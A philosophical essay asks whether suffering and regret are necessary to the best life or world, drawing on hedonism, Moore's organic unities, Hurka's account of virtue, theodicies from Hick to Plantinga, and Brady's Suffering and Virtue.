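# Whether regret and suffering are necessary to the greatest good

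## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the best possible life, or the best possible world, would contain any suffering or regret. Those who say it would usually think that pain contributes something nothing else could. Others think pain is at most something to accept for the sake of other goods, and would prefer to have those goods without it. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "necessary" and "greatest good" can each mean several things.

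In one version of her life, a cook opens a restaurant at thirty and loses it within two years. She owes her brother money, sleeps badly all winter, and keeps regretting that she signed a bad lease. Then she takes an evening bookkeeping class, where she meets her future husband. They have a daughter. She ends up teaching cookery, does it well, and at seventy calls herself happy. In the other version, the lease is sound, and the restaurant makes money until she tires of it and sells. She still marries the same man, has the same daughter, teaches cookery well, and calls herself happy at seventy.

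The second life looks better if it has everything the first one has except the miserable winter. But she took the class because the restaurant failed, and her patience with students who burn things may also come from that winter, as may some of the pleasure she takes in a quiet evening. If removing the failure removes these too, the two lives are quite different, and it is no longer obvious which is better. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a life one can keep while removing the pain.

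### The best life and the best world

The greatest good is the best thing attainable, which can mean the best life for one person or the best state of the whole world. Philosophers use the phrase "good for" to mark this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines a person's well-being as what is good for that person and separates it from other kinds of value. For example, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting.

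Something can easily be good in one of these senses but not the other. If the cook's frank account of her bankruptcy saves thirty students from signing bad leases, her failure may have made her own life worse and the world better. A surgeon's excellent life depends on a great deal of suffering, but none of it has to be the surgeon's own. And someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer can think that a punishment makes the world better even if it benefits nobody.

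G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" adds nothing to "good". When I call pleasure my own good, he said, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this assumes what Moore set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every value judgment we want to make. That reply seems right, and the surgeon's case needs both "good" and "good for".

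### Suffering and regret

Michael Brady, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that the person having it wants to stop. On his account, an unpleasant experience consists of a sensation and a desire that the sensation not be occurring. The person suffers only if she also has a live desire that this whole experience not be occurring, so an experience can be unpleasant without being suffering. One attraction of the account, as Stonestreet notes in her review of Brady's *Suffering and Virtue*, is that relief can come when either the sensation or the desire to be rid of it stops.

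An online essay, *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, makes a similar distinction. It treats unpleasantness as the opposite of pleasure, and says suffering also involves a desire that pulls at a person's attention. An unpleasant experience that someone could easily ignore would be mild suffering at most. The philosopher Daniel Haybron gives the example of a refrigerator that whines all day until you stop noticing it, and when it cuts out, the sudden silence is glorious. He takes this to show that you had been having an unpleasant experience without being aware of it. He may be right, but on Brady's definition you were not suffering, because you were not actively wanting the experience to end.

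Regret is a painful feeling that something, usually one's own choice, should have gone otherwise. People often use the word interchangeably with disappointment, guilt and remorse, but the feelings can be roughly distinguished. Disappointment requires only an unfulfilled hope, so the cook can be disappointed by rain on opening night even though she didn't choose it. Guilt requires the belief that one has done wrong. She may feel guilty about hiding the debts from her brother but only regret the lease, which wronged nobody. Remorse is guilt focused on the harm, with a wish to undo it.

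Regret and suffering can also occur separately. A toothache is suffering without regret. At seventy the cook may still feel a pang of regret about her brother's money but refuse a pill that would remove the feeling, because she thinks it is the right thing to feel (philosophers dispute when regret is). Her regret is unpleasant, but she does not want it gone, so by Brady's test she is not suffering. A life might therefore need regret without needing suffering.

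A person can have the capacity to suffer without suffering. A father who would be devastated by his child's death has that capacity, and it may be closely connected to his love for the child, but if the child outlives him, he never suffers that grief. So a successful argument that love requires vulnerability would show only that the best life belongs to someone who *could* suffer. Who has the capacity depends on how suffering is defined. On Brady's account, whether young children and animals can suffer depends on whether they can have second-order attitudes, since wanting a sensation to go away is only a first-order desire.

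### Hedonism and the arithmetic of pain

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain or suffering is bad in itself. A hedonist can still accept that any number of pains are useful, because something bad in itself can have good effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the example of a painful bite that teaches the victim to avoid worse bites.

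Epicurus, in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, already reasoned this way around 300 BC. Every pain is an evil, he wrote, yet not every pain is one to avoid, since enduring some pains for a long time brings a greater pleasure. One has to compare. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, made the comparison look like bookkeeping, with intensity and duration as the main entries. In its simplest form the value of a life is

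$$V = \sum_i p_i t_i - \sum_j q_j s_j$$

where each pleasure has intensity $p_i$ and duration $t_i$, and each pain has intensity $q_j$ and duration $s_j$.

Removing one pain while holding everything else fixed raises $V$ by exactly the size of that pain. So a life with the pain in it can be the best only if removing the pain would also remove a larger amount of pleasure. Suppose the cook's bad winter contains 100 units of pain and the marriage it led to brings 900 units of pleasure. If she would otherwise have stayed alone, with nothing in the marriage's place, the failure leaves her 800 ahead. If she could have met the same man at a party, she would have been 100 better off meeting him there and avoiding the bankruptcy. If a thriving restaurant would have led to a different marriage worth 850, the failure leaves her 50 worse off, even though the marriage it led to brings nine times as much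 pleasure as the winter brought pain. People who say that a disaster was worth it tend to consider only the first alternative.

Feldman observes in *Hedonism* (2001) that hedonists value a possible world the same way they value a life, by its balance of pleasure over pain. To find the best world, they apply the test for the best life to everyone's pleasure and pain combined. One person's agony can then be part of the best attainable world if it brings others enough pleasure and that pleasure can't be produced with less pain.

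If we simply add up pleasure and subtract pain, a long enough life of faint pleasure is better than a rich human life. Suppose a soul can choose between eighty years as a human, averaging 10 units of pleasure a year, and life as an oyster, which feels a hundredth of a unit a year for as long as the soul likes. The human life totals 800 units, and the oyster's passes that after 80,000 years. Many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length, even if it contained no pain. John Stuart Mill defended hedonism by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know both kinds prefer the higher ones. Critics have long answered that if nobility makes a pleasure better, then something other than pleasure matters. Mill's view allows a higher pleasure to outweigh a much larger pain, but the pain is still bad, and the same pleasure without it would be better.

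Others deny that a life's value is just the sum of its well-being. J. David Velleman argued that a life which starts badly and improves can be better than one which declines, even when both contain the same total well-being. But his argument doesn't make the cook's bad winter necessary, because a life can also improve by going from pleasant to wonderful.

### Getting what one wants, and living well

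Desire theories say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On these theories, suffering makes a life worse almost by definition, because suffering on Brady's account includes two unfulfilled desires. But people also have desires about how their lives go as a whole, and some versions of the theory rank those above passing wishes. If someone wants most of all to have earned what she has through struggle, she can get that only with some hardship, so on such a theory the best life for her may well include suffering.

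The eudaimonic view takes its name from *eudaimonia*, a Greek word translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". It holds that a good life consists in living and acting well, through virtue, achievement, knowledge and friendship, and that feeling good is not enough. Aristotle reached this view by asking what the characteristic activity of a human being is. He answered that it is the exercise of reason, and concluded that the human good is to exercise reason well, in accordance with the virtues. A standard objection is that he confuses being a good specimen of humanity with having a life that is good for oneself. Someone might grant that the just man is the better human being and still think that the successful crook has the better time.

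This view leaves more room for suffering than hedonism does, because feeling bad no longer settles whether a life is going badly, and because, as Brady argues, some virtues look like good ways of responding to bad things. But the difference is easy to exaggerate. O'Keefe (2015) says in *Hedonistic Theories of Well Being in Antiquity* that both Plato and Aristotle believed the best life would be pleasant. Knowledge and friendship are not usually painful, so a eudaimonist who wants to include suffering in the best life has to identify a particular excellence that requires it.

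### Enjoying a painful climb

A climber on a cold rock face has burning forearms and numb fingers, and she is enjoying herself. Whether her climb counts as pleasure depends on what pleasure is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Some theories treat pleasure as a felt quality of experience. Shelly Kagan, for instance, suggested that experiences vary in pleasantness much as sounds vary in loudness. On that view, much of the climb counts as unpleasant, even if it is also exhilarating. Other theories explain pleasure by an attitude. Fred Feldman takes the basic state to be the attitude of being pleased that something is the case, while Chris Heathwood takes it to be wanting something to be the case and believing that it is. Their best argument is the variety of pleasures. Feldman describes a man on a beach who delights in the smell of salt air and the warmth of the sun on his skin, two sensations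 that seem to have nothing in common except that he likes them. Defenders of felt quality reply that the two sensations differ but their pleasantness feels the same, which is hard to check by introspection.

Enjoyment, unlike pleasant sensation, is an attitude towards an activity or a state of affairs. A climber can dislike the pain in her fingers and still enjoy the climb, because the two attitudes have different objects. She can also enjoy the difficulty itself, in which case the pain is part of what she enjoys. If she doesn't want the experience to end, she is in pain but not suffering by Brady's definition. Two hedonists could agree on every fact about her afternoon and still disagree about whether it made her life better or worse.

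The same distinction allows for a happy life with hardly any sensation. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) retells Feldman's story of Stoicus, a quiet philosopher who wants peace and gets it. He has no sensory pleasure or pain, but he enjoys his life and dies content. Anyone who thinks a good life must include some pain needs to explain what Stoicus lacks.

### Four ways in which suffering could be necessary

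People who say that suffering is necessary to the good may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Suffering might be a component of the good, meaning that the good would not be the same good without it. O'Keefe illustrates this with Aristotle, for whom wealth is a means to happiness, whereas time with friends is part of what happiness consists in. Suppose the best thing in the cook's life is that she came back from ruin. She could not have come back without having been ruined, so that good logically requires the ruin. Whether it also requires misery is a separate question, since some people go bankrupt without being miserable. Moore thought there were such "mixed goods", wholes that are good although an essential element of them is bad. No experiment can show that recovering from ruin is worth more than never being ruined, but arguments and people's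 judgments about carefully described cases bear on the question. These judgments can be mistaken, but every theory of well-being relies on them at some point.

When suffering is a means, it helps to cause something good, and another cause could take its place. The bankruptcy taught the cook to read a balance sheet, but a good course would have done so too. People who call a painful means "necessary" usually mean that human beings, as they are, cannot learn the lesson any other way. This claim is stronger, but it is still about causes, and a better teacher or a new drug could make it false. Experiments can test it, and so can studies that follow people over years, if they include people who did not suffer.

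Contrast is the claim that nobody can appreciate the good without having known the bad. Epicurus wrote that bread and water give the highest pleasure to someone who needs them, but he did not conclude that we should go hungry. O'Keefe explains that the Epicureans distinguished the pleasure of eating while hungry from the pleasure of having eaten and lacking nothing. They held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, and that after this it can vary but cannot grow. For the mind, that limit was tranquillity, a state free of anxiety and regret. Their rivals the Cyrenaics recognised only active pleasures, such as eating while hungry, and scoffed that on the Epicurean theory the happiest person is asleep or dead.

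If the Cyrenaics were right, many of the best pleasures must follow some want, though an ordinary appetite before dinner is hardly suffering. Creating a need in order to meet it also seems odd. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you with a fierce craving for it every morning, which you can always satisfy without trouble or expense. Nobody has reason to start taking it, however many satisfied cravings it would add to a life. The parallel with hunger is imperfect, because relieving hunger feels good. Laboratory studies can measure how much better things feel after pain, but people who have felt very little pain provide a harder test, because their enjoyment should be weak if contrast is strictly necessary.

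The remaining claim is that a particular good depended on a particular past. The cook's daughter exists because of an evening class, which her mother took because the restaurant failed. This may be true without showing that a good life needs suffering. Had the restaurant thrived, the cook might have had another child and loved that one as much. The claim leaves open whether goods of the same kind come about in other ways. Life histories are the natural evidence for it, but they record only what happened, and the biographer has to guess what would have happened otherwise.

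## Whether a good whole can need an evil part

Suffering can be part of the greatest good only if some whole that contains an evil is better than every attainable whole that lacks one. G. E. Moore thought this was possible in principle, but that we have no reason to believe it of any actual evil. His argument, in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), depends on how the value of a whole relates to the values of its parts.

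### Adding up a whole

According to Moore's principle of organic unities, a combination of things can be worth more, or less, than those things would add up to if each existed alone. Thomas Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, gives a simple case: two states would each be worth 5 units alone, but together they are worth 15. Moore did not think that the parts become more valuable when they combine. On his view each is still worth 5, and the other 5 belongs to the combination. He called that extra amount the value of the thing *as a whole*, and the total its value *on the whole*:

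$$V_{\text{on the whole}} = V_{\text{as a whole}} + \sum_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value of each part.

Punishment was one of Moore's examples. Suppose a man's cruelty is worth −10 and the pain of his punishment −6. If it is fitting for cruel people to suffer, the combination might have an additional value of 9 as a whole, which brings the total to −7. Adding the second evil would then be better than leaving the cruelty unpunished, even without any deterrence. But the total is still negative, and Moore saw no reason to think that a whole made up only of wickedness and pain is ever good.

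Another method lets the parts change value when they combine, so that the deserved pain goes from −6 to 3. The two methods can always reach the same total, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, but they have different implications for how we should feel. If deserved pain has become good, the right response to it is joy. Most of us would think better of a judge who was satisfied that the sentence was just but still sorry about the pain. On Moore's method, the sorrow makes sense because the pain is still worth −6. His method also implies that an illness said to have "turned out to be a good thing" is still as bad as it ever was, though it may belong to a good whole.

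In some cases, Hurka prefers to give the extra value to the part rather than the whole. Derek Parfit imagined someone who works to preserve Venice, and whose efforts succeed after his death. It is natural to think that this success makes his work more valuable, and rather strained to give the extra value to a whole made up of the work and the later city. If a novelist spends a miserable decade writing a good book, the book's success may likewise make the decade more valuable. But the success adds value to the writing, and it isn't obvious why it should also add value to the misery.

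### Pitying real people and imaginary ones

Moore's main examples of mixed goods are courage and compassion. Compassion combines an awareness of someone's pain with a feeling against that pain. Moore argued that the feeling is not good by itself, because nobody would admire a man who pitied somebody's happiness or grimly endured something beautiful. So if compassion is admirable in itself, that is partly because it includes the thought of something bad, and a mind with no idea of evil could not have it.

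But thinking of pain is different from being in pain. A spectator at *King Lear* pities an old man whose daughters have shut him out in a storm, even though the man does not exist. Moore considered the appreciation of tragedy a great good, and concluded that compassion needs only an imagined evil.

He did think that compassion for a real sufferer, whom one correctly believes to be suffering, was better as a whole than compassion for a fictional one. (He saw no such difference with cruelty, and earlier in *The Ideal* he finds the enjoyment of imaginary pain just as odious in itself as the enjoyment of real pain.) Suppose, for illustration, that the suffering is worth −10, the pity 4, and the extra value of pitying someone real 1.

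| State of things | Sum | Value on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers and nobody pities her | −10 | −10 |
| Someone suffers and a friend pities her | −10 + 4 + 1 | −5 |
| Nobody suffers and nobody feels pity | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody suffers and someone pities an imagined sufferer | 4 | 4 |

Moore concluded that no actual evil belongs in what he called the Ideal, because real suffering brings the total below zero even when someone pities it. He thought the Ideal should include the thought of evil, since a world without that thought would lose the 4 and gain nothing. He also concluded that where suffering already exists, pity is worth having for its own sake, even if it leads no one to help, because it raises the total from −10 to −5.

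It is worth seeing how little the value of compassion has to do with the first conclusion. Let $s$ be the badness of the suffering, $a$ the value of the pity, and $c$ the extra value of pitying someone real. Real suffering with pity is better than imagined suffering with pity only if

$$-s + a + c > a, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad c > s.$$

However valuable compassion is, it gives us no reason to want real suffering, because a spectator of imagined suffering feels it too. The suffering's being real can add only the extra value $c$, and Moore judged that $c$ is never big enough to make up for the badness of the suffering, $s$.

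He offered this as a judgment about value, and admitted that it could have been otherwise. It is hard to disagree with him in the case of a single sufferer and a single friend. Nobody would give a friend a toothache in order to feel sorry for her, and if somebody did, his sorrow would not make up for it.

Hurka thinks Moore was wrong to divide compassion into parts, because a feeling of pity is defined by what it is about and would not be the same feeling without the thought of pain. If he is right, pity for Lear is a good feeling about an imaginary evil, not a whole with an evil part. This doesn't undermine Moore's conclusions, but his mixed goods then seem much less paradoxical than their name suggests, because the ones that are good on the whole contain no real suffering.

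Courage fits the pattern less well than compassion does, because we can pity someone by watching *Lear* but can't be brave by reading about a shipwreck. Hurka complains that Moore cared almost exclusively about contemplating good things and neglected wanting them and working for them. This neglect matters here because courage involves acting. A woman can act bravely without real danger if she runs into a building that she wrongly believes is burning. But Moore himself thought that falsely believing the evil exists makes a worse good than our ordinary attitude to fiction, and a world that got all its courage from false alarms would be an odd ideal. So the case for needing real danger is stronger than the case for needing real pain. Even so, there can be danger without suffering, as when a firefighter acts bravely and everybody gets out unhurt.

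### Whether sorrow at a play is suffering

The spectator's sorrow at Lear's imaginary pain is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes compassion, in Moore's theory, as a pain at someone else's pain, and Moore held that the consciousness of intense pain is a great evil by itself. If the spectator's sorrow is a pain of that kind, tragedy brings an actual evil into the Ideal, and Moore's first two conclusions conflict.

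On Brady's definition, most spectators of a tragedy are not suffering. They may feel wretched throughout the last act, but they don't want the experience to stop, and would complain if the play ended early. A spectator whose daughter died last month may be desperate to leave. If so, she is suffering, but the value of tragedy doesn't depend on her being there.

That won't satisfy someone who thinks unpleasantness is bad in itself even when people want it. If the spectator's unpleasantness counts as −1, the evening comes to 4 − 1 = 3, which is still good but includes a small real evil. David Hume suggested in "Of Tragedy" (1757) that the eloquence of a good play turns the audience's distress into pleasure, so there may be nothing unpleasant left to count. If some unpleasantness remains, we need to know whether anyone could feel the pity without it.

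Hurka's theory allows for compassion without unpleasant feeling. He holds that one can love a good by wanting it, working for it, or taking pleasure in it. If one can oppose an evil in the same three ways, only the third, being pained by it, has to feel bad. A nurse can want a patient's pain gone and work hard to end it while feeling cheerful. If that is all compassion requires, the Ideal doesn't need the −1. But many people would find something lacking in a spectator who watched Lear carry in his dead daughter and calmly wished that things had gone otherwise. If they are right, Moore has to let some unpleasantness into the Ideal, but still no suffering in Brady's sense.

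Perhaps nobody could pity Lear properly without having suffered a little first. Some past suffering would then be a means to the pity. This claim is about how people learn what pain is like, so evidence about people who have felt hardly any pain could count for or against it.

### How much virtue is worth

*Value Theory* (Hurka, 2014) builds a general account of virtue from basic goods, such as pleasure and knowledge, and basic evils, such as pain. Loving a good for its own sake is a further good, and so is hating an evil. Loving an evil or hating a good is a further evil. So it is good to be pleased by a friend's promotion and pained by her illness, and bad to resent the promotion or enjoy the illness. Virtue consists of attitudes that fit their objects in this way, and vice of attitudes that oppose them.

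On this account, a world without evil could contain plenty of virtue. Its inhabitants could love one another's pleasures and discoveries, and take pleasure in one another's kindness. They would lack only some of the virtues that consist in hating an evil, since they could have others by hating imaginary evils.

Whether real suffering could be justified as part of a good whole depends on how much an attitude is worth compared with its object. Philosophers of Moore's period disagreed about this. W. D. Ross held that virtue is infinitely more valuable than any other good. Hastings Rashdall thought that an attitude is always worth more than its object. Hurka generalises Moore's view of pity and holds that an attitude is always worth less than its object.

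If suffering has a value of −10, pity for it might have a value of 12 under Rashdall's rule. The total would then be 2, so it would be better for someone to suffer and be pitied than for nobody to suffer. On Ross's view, any agony would be worthwhile if it made someone slightly kinder. Under Hurka's limit, the pity has a value of less than 10, so the total stays below zero.

He defends the limit mostly with examples. He argues that it can't be better for a man to have a vicious impulse and be ashamed of it than to have neither. He also argues that if virtue were infinitely valuable, a virtuous person in unremitting agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and would be worse off if he became slightly less virtuous and ecstatically happy. Virtue can still matter a lot under this limit. If an attitude can be worth half as much as its object, trying to give somebody else 10 units of pleasure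 is worth 5, more than one unit of pleasure for oneself.

There is a gap in the limit, however. Hurka states it for one attitude and its own object, and a single pain can be the object of many attitudes. Three friends who pity the same sufferer, at 4 each, come to 12 and outweigh her −10. Attitudes can also pile up on each other. If pity is good, then admiring the pity is good, and so is admiring the admiration. Suppose each is worth a fraction $r$ of the one before. The whole series is then worth

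$$s(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{s\,r}{1-r}$$

which is more than the original suffering was bad as soon as $r$ is greater than one half.

Moore's comparison with fiction still holds with three people, since three people can pity Lear as well. But if pitying someone real adds an extra 1 for each person, eleven friends are enough to make a real toothache (−10 + 44 + 11 = 45) better than an imaginary one (44). Nobody should believe that, especially anyone who plans to have a machine maximise the formula. Either such values don't simply add up from one person to the next, or the limit has to apply to all the attitudes towards an evil taken together. The second repair seems closer to what Moore and Hurka had in mind, though it awkwardly makes each new friend's pity worth less than the last one's.

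Aristotelians deny that virtue is less valuable than its objects. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* argues against Hurka that the value of virtue differs from the goodness of states of affairs and is in some sense greater. If it does differ in kind, we can't include it in Moore's sum, and it doesn't follow that a state of affairs with both suffering and compassion is better than one with neither. A person could have more reason to care about being compassionate than about being comfortable and still have no reason to want anyone to be in pain.

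Glen Pettigrove attacks the related idea that our attitudes should be proportionate to the value of their objects. Pinsent, in *Commentary*, calls the attack powerful and cites Hurka as one of its targets. The attack has some merit. A father can be wonderfully tender about his child's grazed knee, and his tenderness isn't trivial just because the graze is. So the worth of an attitude may depend less on the value of its object than Hurka supposes. It would still be wrong to graze the child's knee to prompt the tenderness.

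### Virtue won through hardship

Theodicists, who try to explain why a perfectly good God would allow evil, have the most reason to disagree with Moore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* describes their problem. If God knows everything, can do anything logically possible and always acts for the best, we would expect to live in the best of all possible worlds, as Leibniz thought we do. Yet the world is full of suffering and death. Pain's value as a teacher does not justify it, because an omnipotent being could teach the same lessons without pain. Theodicists therefore need goods that logically require evil.

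John Hick proposed one in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He argued that God created human beings unfinished, in a world hard enough for them to grow up in. Someone who becomes good by meeting temptations and overcoming them is, on his view, good in a richer and more valuable way than someone whom God had simply created good. (Brady has developed a secular version of the argument.)

Moore's point about fiction doesn't answer Hick, because Hick values how a person came by her character. A spectator can share the compassion of Lear's friends, but watching a play can't give her a history of overcoming hardship. In Moore's terms, suppose patience is worth 10 however one acquires it, and the hardship that produced it is worth −8. Hard-won patience is then better than ready-made patience only if having won it is worth more than 8. Some people would put it that high for a moderate hardship. That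 is much harder to believe for a child's leukaemia, and some hardships leave people bitter or kill them before they can learn anything. Hick acknowledged that much suffering seems to do no good, and appealed to mystery and to further growth after death.

J. L. Mackie, an atheist, had already objected to this kind of theodicy in "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955). He called pain a first-order evil, and he called sympathy and heroism second-order goods because they are responses to first-order evils. But pain also makes second-order evils possible, such as cruelty and cowardice. With the numbers used above, a bystander's pity for a man who has fallen in the street improves a −10 to −5, but another bystander's laughter might lower it to −14. If second-order goods matter enough to justify the pain, second-order evils must matter enough to count against it, and a good God would want to prevent those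 as well.

Theodicists usually answer that cruelty comes from free choice, and that freedom is worth the risk. Mackie replied that it is logically possible for a person to always freely choose well, so an omnipotent God could have created only people like that, and a good God would have preferred to.

Hick compared such people to patients acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. They might feel free, but they would not be free in relation to the God who had arranged their choices. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, gave a more technical answer, which Adams (2008) sets out in *Plantinga on "Felix Culpa"*. Plantinga assumes that nothing determines a free choice, but that there are still truths about what each possible person would freely do in each situation. Perhaps Adam would eat the apple in Eden but not in Shangri-La. God does not decide these truths. So if Adam would eat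 the apple in Eden, God cannot create the world in which Adam is free in Eden and does not eat it, even though that world involves no contradiction. Possibly, every free person God could create would go wrong at least once, whatever the circumstances. Plantinga calls this transworld depravity. His argument requires only that it be possible, because he is trying to show that God's existence is consistent with evil.

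Many philosophers, Adams among them, doubt that there are any such truths about choices nobody has made. But even if Plantinga is right, he has shown only that evil might be unavoidable. Sin would be something God had to accept in order to create free people, and it would contribute nothing of its own. The best attainable world would contain some sin, but it would be worse than the best world we can describe, which has none. As Adams points out, Plantinga was still conceding to Mackie at this stage, at least for the sake of argument, that God would have made free people who never sin if that had been possible.

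### Worlds that need redeeming

Plantinga later made a much bolder argument, named after the Easter hymn that calls Adam's sin a *felix culpa*, or "happy fault", because it brought so great a redeemer. He proposes that God wanted a world with two very great goods: the Incarnation, in which God becomes human, and the atonement, which reconciles sinners to God through Christ's suffering. Atonement requires something to atone for, so any world that contains these goods must also contain sin and suffering.

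Moore considered this kind of argument valid in principle. In this argument, evil is a component of the best worlds, and no amount of power could provide the atonement without it. Its defenders still have to show that the atonement is good enough.

Adams distinguishes three assumptions that Plantinga might make about the value of Incarnation and atonement. The strong assumption is that every world above a certain level of goodness contains them. The moderate assumption is that, among worlds with the same free people, those where the people sin and are offered redemption are better than those where they never sin. (A sinless world with ten times as many people might still be better than either.) The weak assumption is that some very good worlds contain Incarnation and atonement. Plantinga suggests that the weak assumption is enough for his argument, but Adams shows that it isn't, because it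 leaves open that for every redeemed world there is a better one in which the same people never sinned.

So Plantinga needs at least the moderate assumption, and ordinary cases count against it. However well a surgeon repairs a child's crushed hand, nobody thinks the child is better off than if the hand had never been crushed. Plantinga can reply that God's sacrifice is unlike anything a surgeon does. He holds that the goodness of God outweighs any quantity of created good or evil. But on his view God exists in the sinless worlds too, and presumably loves the people in them just as much. Sin adds an occasion for that love to take the form of sacrifice, and this addition has to outweigh all the sin and suffering in history. A Christian may have grounds for believing that it does, and Plantinga is writing mainly to help Christians make sense of evil. Someone who doesn't value the atonement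 as they do can keep Moore's position.

Adams, herself a Christian philosopher, raises a different objection, which separates God's goodness as the maker of a cosmos from God's goodness to the individual people in it. A blob of bilious green may make a Monet better, but that is no comfort to a person whose life plays the same part in the world. On the moderate assumption, God could have given the very same people lives without sin or suffering, and chose not to for the sake of a better world. Plantinga considers the charge that this would be using people as means, and replies that employers use their employees as means without doing anything wrong. The comparison doesn't help him much, because employees agree to take the job and get paid for it.

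In a passage quoted in Haywood's *O Felix Culpa … Christus Resurréxit*, Plantinga calls creatures' suffering "a necessary condition of the goodness of the world in question" and adds that by suffering they can be like Christ and take part in his work of redemption. An adult believer might welcome that, but a baby who dies of a fever has no opportunity to take part in that work.

Haywood (2025), in *Strengthening Alvin Plantinga's Felix Culpa Theodicy Through the Addition of Eschatological Hope*, judges the theodicy cogent but thinks it cannot persuade or comfort people without the Christian hope for the life to come. An eternity of happiness would certainly outweigh any finite suffering, and the baby could have it too. But the suffering would be necessary to the best life only if people who had been through it were happier in heaven, or otherwise better off, than people who had never needed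 rescuing.

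## Whether virtue and achievement need suffering

Theodicists have to explain why an omnipotent God would let anybody suffer. Michael Brady has an easier task in his book *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), because he takes the world as he finds it. People fall ill, lose friends and do things they are ashamed of, and he asks what a good life can be like for them. He concludes that it must include some suffering. In outline, as Stonestreet reconstructs it, his argument is this:

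1. Every human life will include some bad circumstances.
2. The fitting response to bad circumstances is to suffer.
3. Virtue consists in responding fittingly to one's circumstances.
4. So a virtuous person will suffer.
5. Virtue is part of what makes a human life good.
6. So a good human life will include suffering.

A eudaimonist will more or less accept steps 3 and 5, while a hedonist will say that virtue is valuable only as a means. Step 1 is true only because of how things happen to be. If we could avoid the bad circumstances, the argument gives no reason to keep them.

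Step 2 needs the most defence. Suppose a man hears that his sister has died, arranges the funeral efficiently and sleeps well. He has done everything useful, but most people would think he hadn't taken in what happened, or hadn't loved her much. Brady thinks grief, remorse, hunger and pain register that something is wrong and move us to put it right.

He accepts that suffering is bad in itself, but holds that it can be part of a relation that is good in itself because it is fitting. This is close to Moore's view of deserved pain, and it has the same limit. Suffering may be part of the best response to a bad situation without being part of the best life. A thief's remorse, for example, may leave things better than if he felt none, but it would have been better still if he hadn't stolen.

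### Pain and remorse as motives

Brady makes two claims that need different evidence: that suffering can itself be a virtuous motive, and that it helps people develop further virtues, such as fortitude, compassion and wisdom.

To support the claim about motives, Brady (2021), in *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, widens the notion of virtue to include excellences of our bodily and emotional systems, much as good eyesight is an excellence of the eyes. He says that pain and remorse qualify because they work better than any feasible alternative. A cook who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away at once and protects the burn for a week. If she saw a small light in the corner of her eye instead of feeling pain, she would often finish plating the dish first.

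But if pain is a virtue because it outperforms the alternatives, it is a means, and somebody might invent a better one. Brady also says that pain is a fitting response to bodily damage, which would be true however good the alternatives were. But it is hard to see what is admirable about fitting pain apart from its usefulness, since nobody thinks less of a patient who has a tooth out under anaesthetic.

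Brady's definition of suffering raises another difficulty. Christian Miller, who discussed the book at a symposium in 2021, imagines an itch so slight that he barely notices it before scratching. He thinks Brady has to call this suffering. Brady (2021), in *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue*, answers that the desire for the sensation to stop may be enough to move the hand, without a further desire to be rid of the unpleasant experience. This answer is sensible, but if mere unpleasantness can make us scratch an itch, perhaps it could make us do other things too, and we would not need to suffer. Brady would have to say that we need a feeling we can't help minding to make us deal with larger problems. This is probably true of people, who will put up with a mild ache for months and see a doctor only when they can't sleep.

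Miller also asked why, if virtue needs suffering, vice doesn't need enjoyment. Brady tentatively answers that selfishness and fear already motivate callousness and cowardice, whereas people need an extra push to apologise and make amends. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend heavily on what people happen to be like. Someone who naturally wanted to make amends would not need remorse to motivate her.

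In a joint commentary for the symposium, Amy Coplan and Heather Battaly object that a repentant criminal doesn't suffer on Brady's definition, because he thinks he deserves to feel bad and wants the feeling to continue. Brady replies that the criminal does mind the feeling, but at a higher level welcomes being in that state. Remorse that didn't bother him, Brady says, would hardly be serious. If Brady is right, a person can refuse a pill against remorse and still be suffering. The cook who keeps her pang about her brother's money may be suffering after all, if the pang still bothers her.

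### Learning virtue the hard way

Brady says that suffering is necessary, though not sufficient, for developing virtues of strength, such as patience and courage; virtues of vulnerability, such as humility and adaptability; and compassion and wisdom.

Snow (2021), in *How Good is Suffering?*, argues that suffering which feels meaningless tends to destroy strength of character, especially when the sufferer has no control over it. In the film *Cool Hand Luke*, for example, a prison boss makes Luke dig a deep hole, fill it in and start again, until it seems to break him. Snow sees the same danger in ordinary illness, such as when nobody can tell a patient how her autoimmune disease will develop and an insurance company decides what treatment she gets. Perhaps, then, only suffering that people find meaningful is necessary for strength.

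Brady replies that people often find meaning in their suffering later, and that responding well to meaningless suffering may take the greatest strength. Both can be right, since Snow's examples show that suffering often damages character and Brady never said it always helps. But someone deciding how much hardship to allow in a child's life needs to know how often suffering helps, and she can't learn that from the claim that it is "necessary but not sufficient".

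Snow also wonders whether one person can easily get both kinds of virtue from the same illness, because humility means admitting one's limits and perseverance often means ignoring them. Brady thinks the two can go together. A footballer who falls ill may accept that she will never be great and still persevere in learning to walk again.

Coplan and Battaly deny that suffering is necessary at all. Following Aristotle, they think that children should learn to love good things and hate bad ones through games, songs, poetry and acting, with some struggle and discomfort but no suffering. Brady finds this unrealistic, because even these children will suffer when they see another child bullied or when a parent dies. They surely will, but it doesn't follow that the suffering educated them. A girl who grieves for her father had already learned to love him. Aristotle himself seems to have been less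 gentle than Coplan and Battaly. Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, quotes him calling punishment a kind of cure and saying that the young should be prone to shame.

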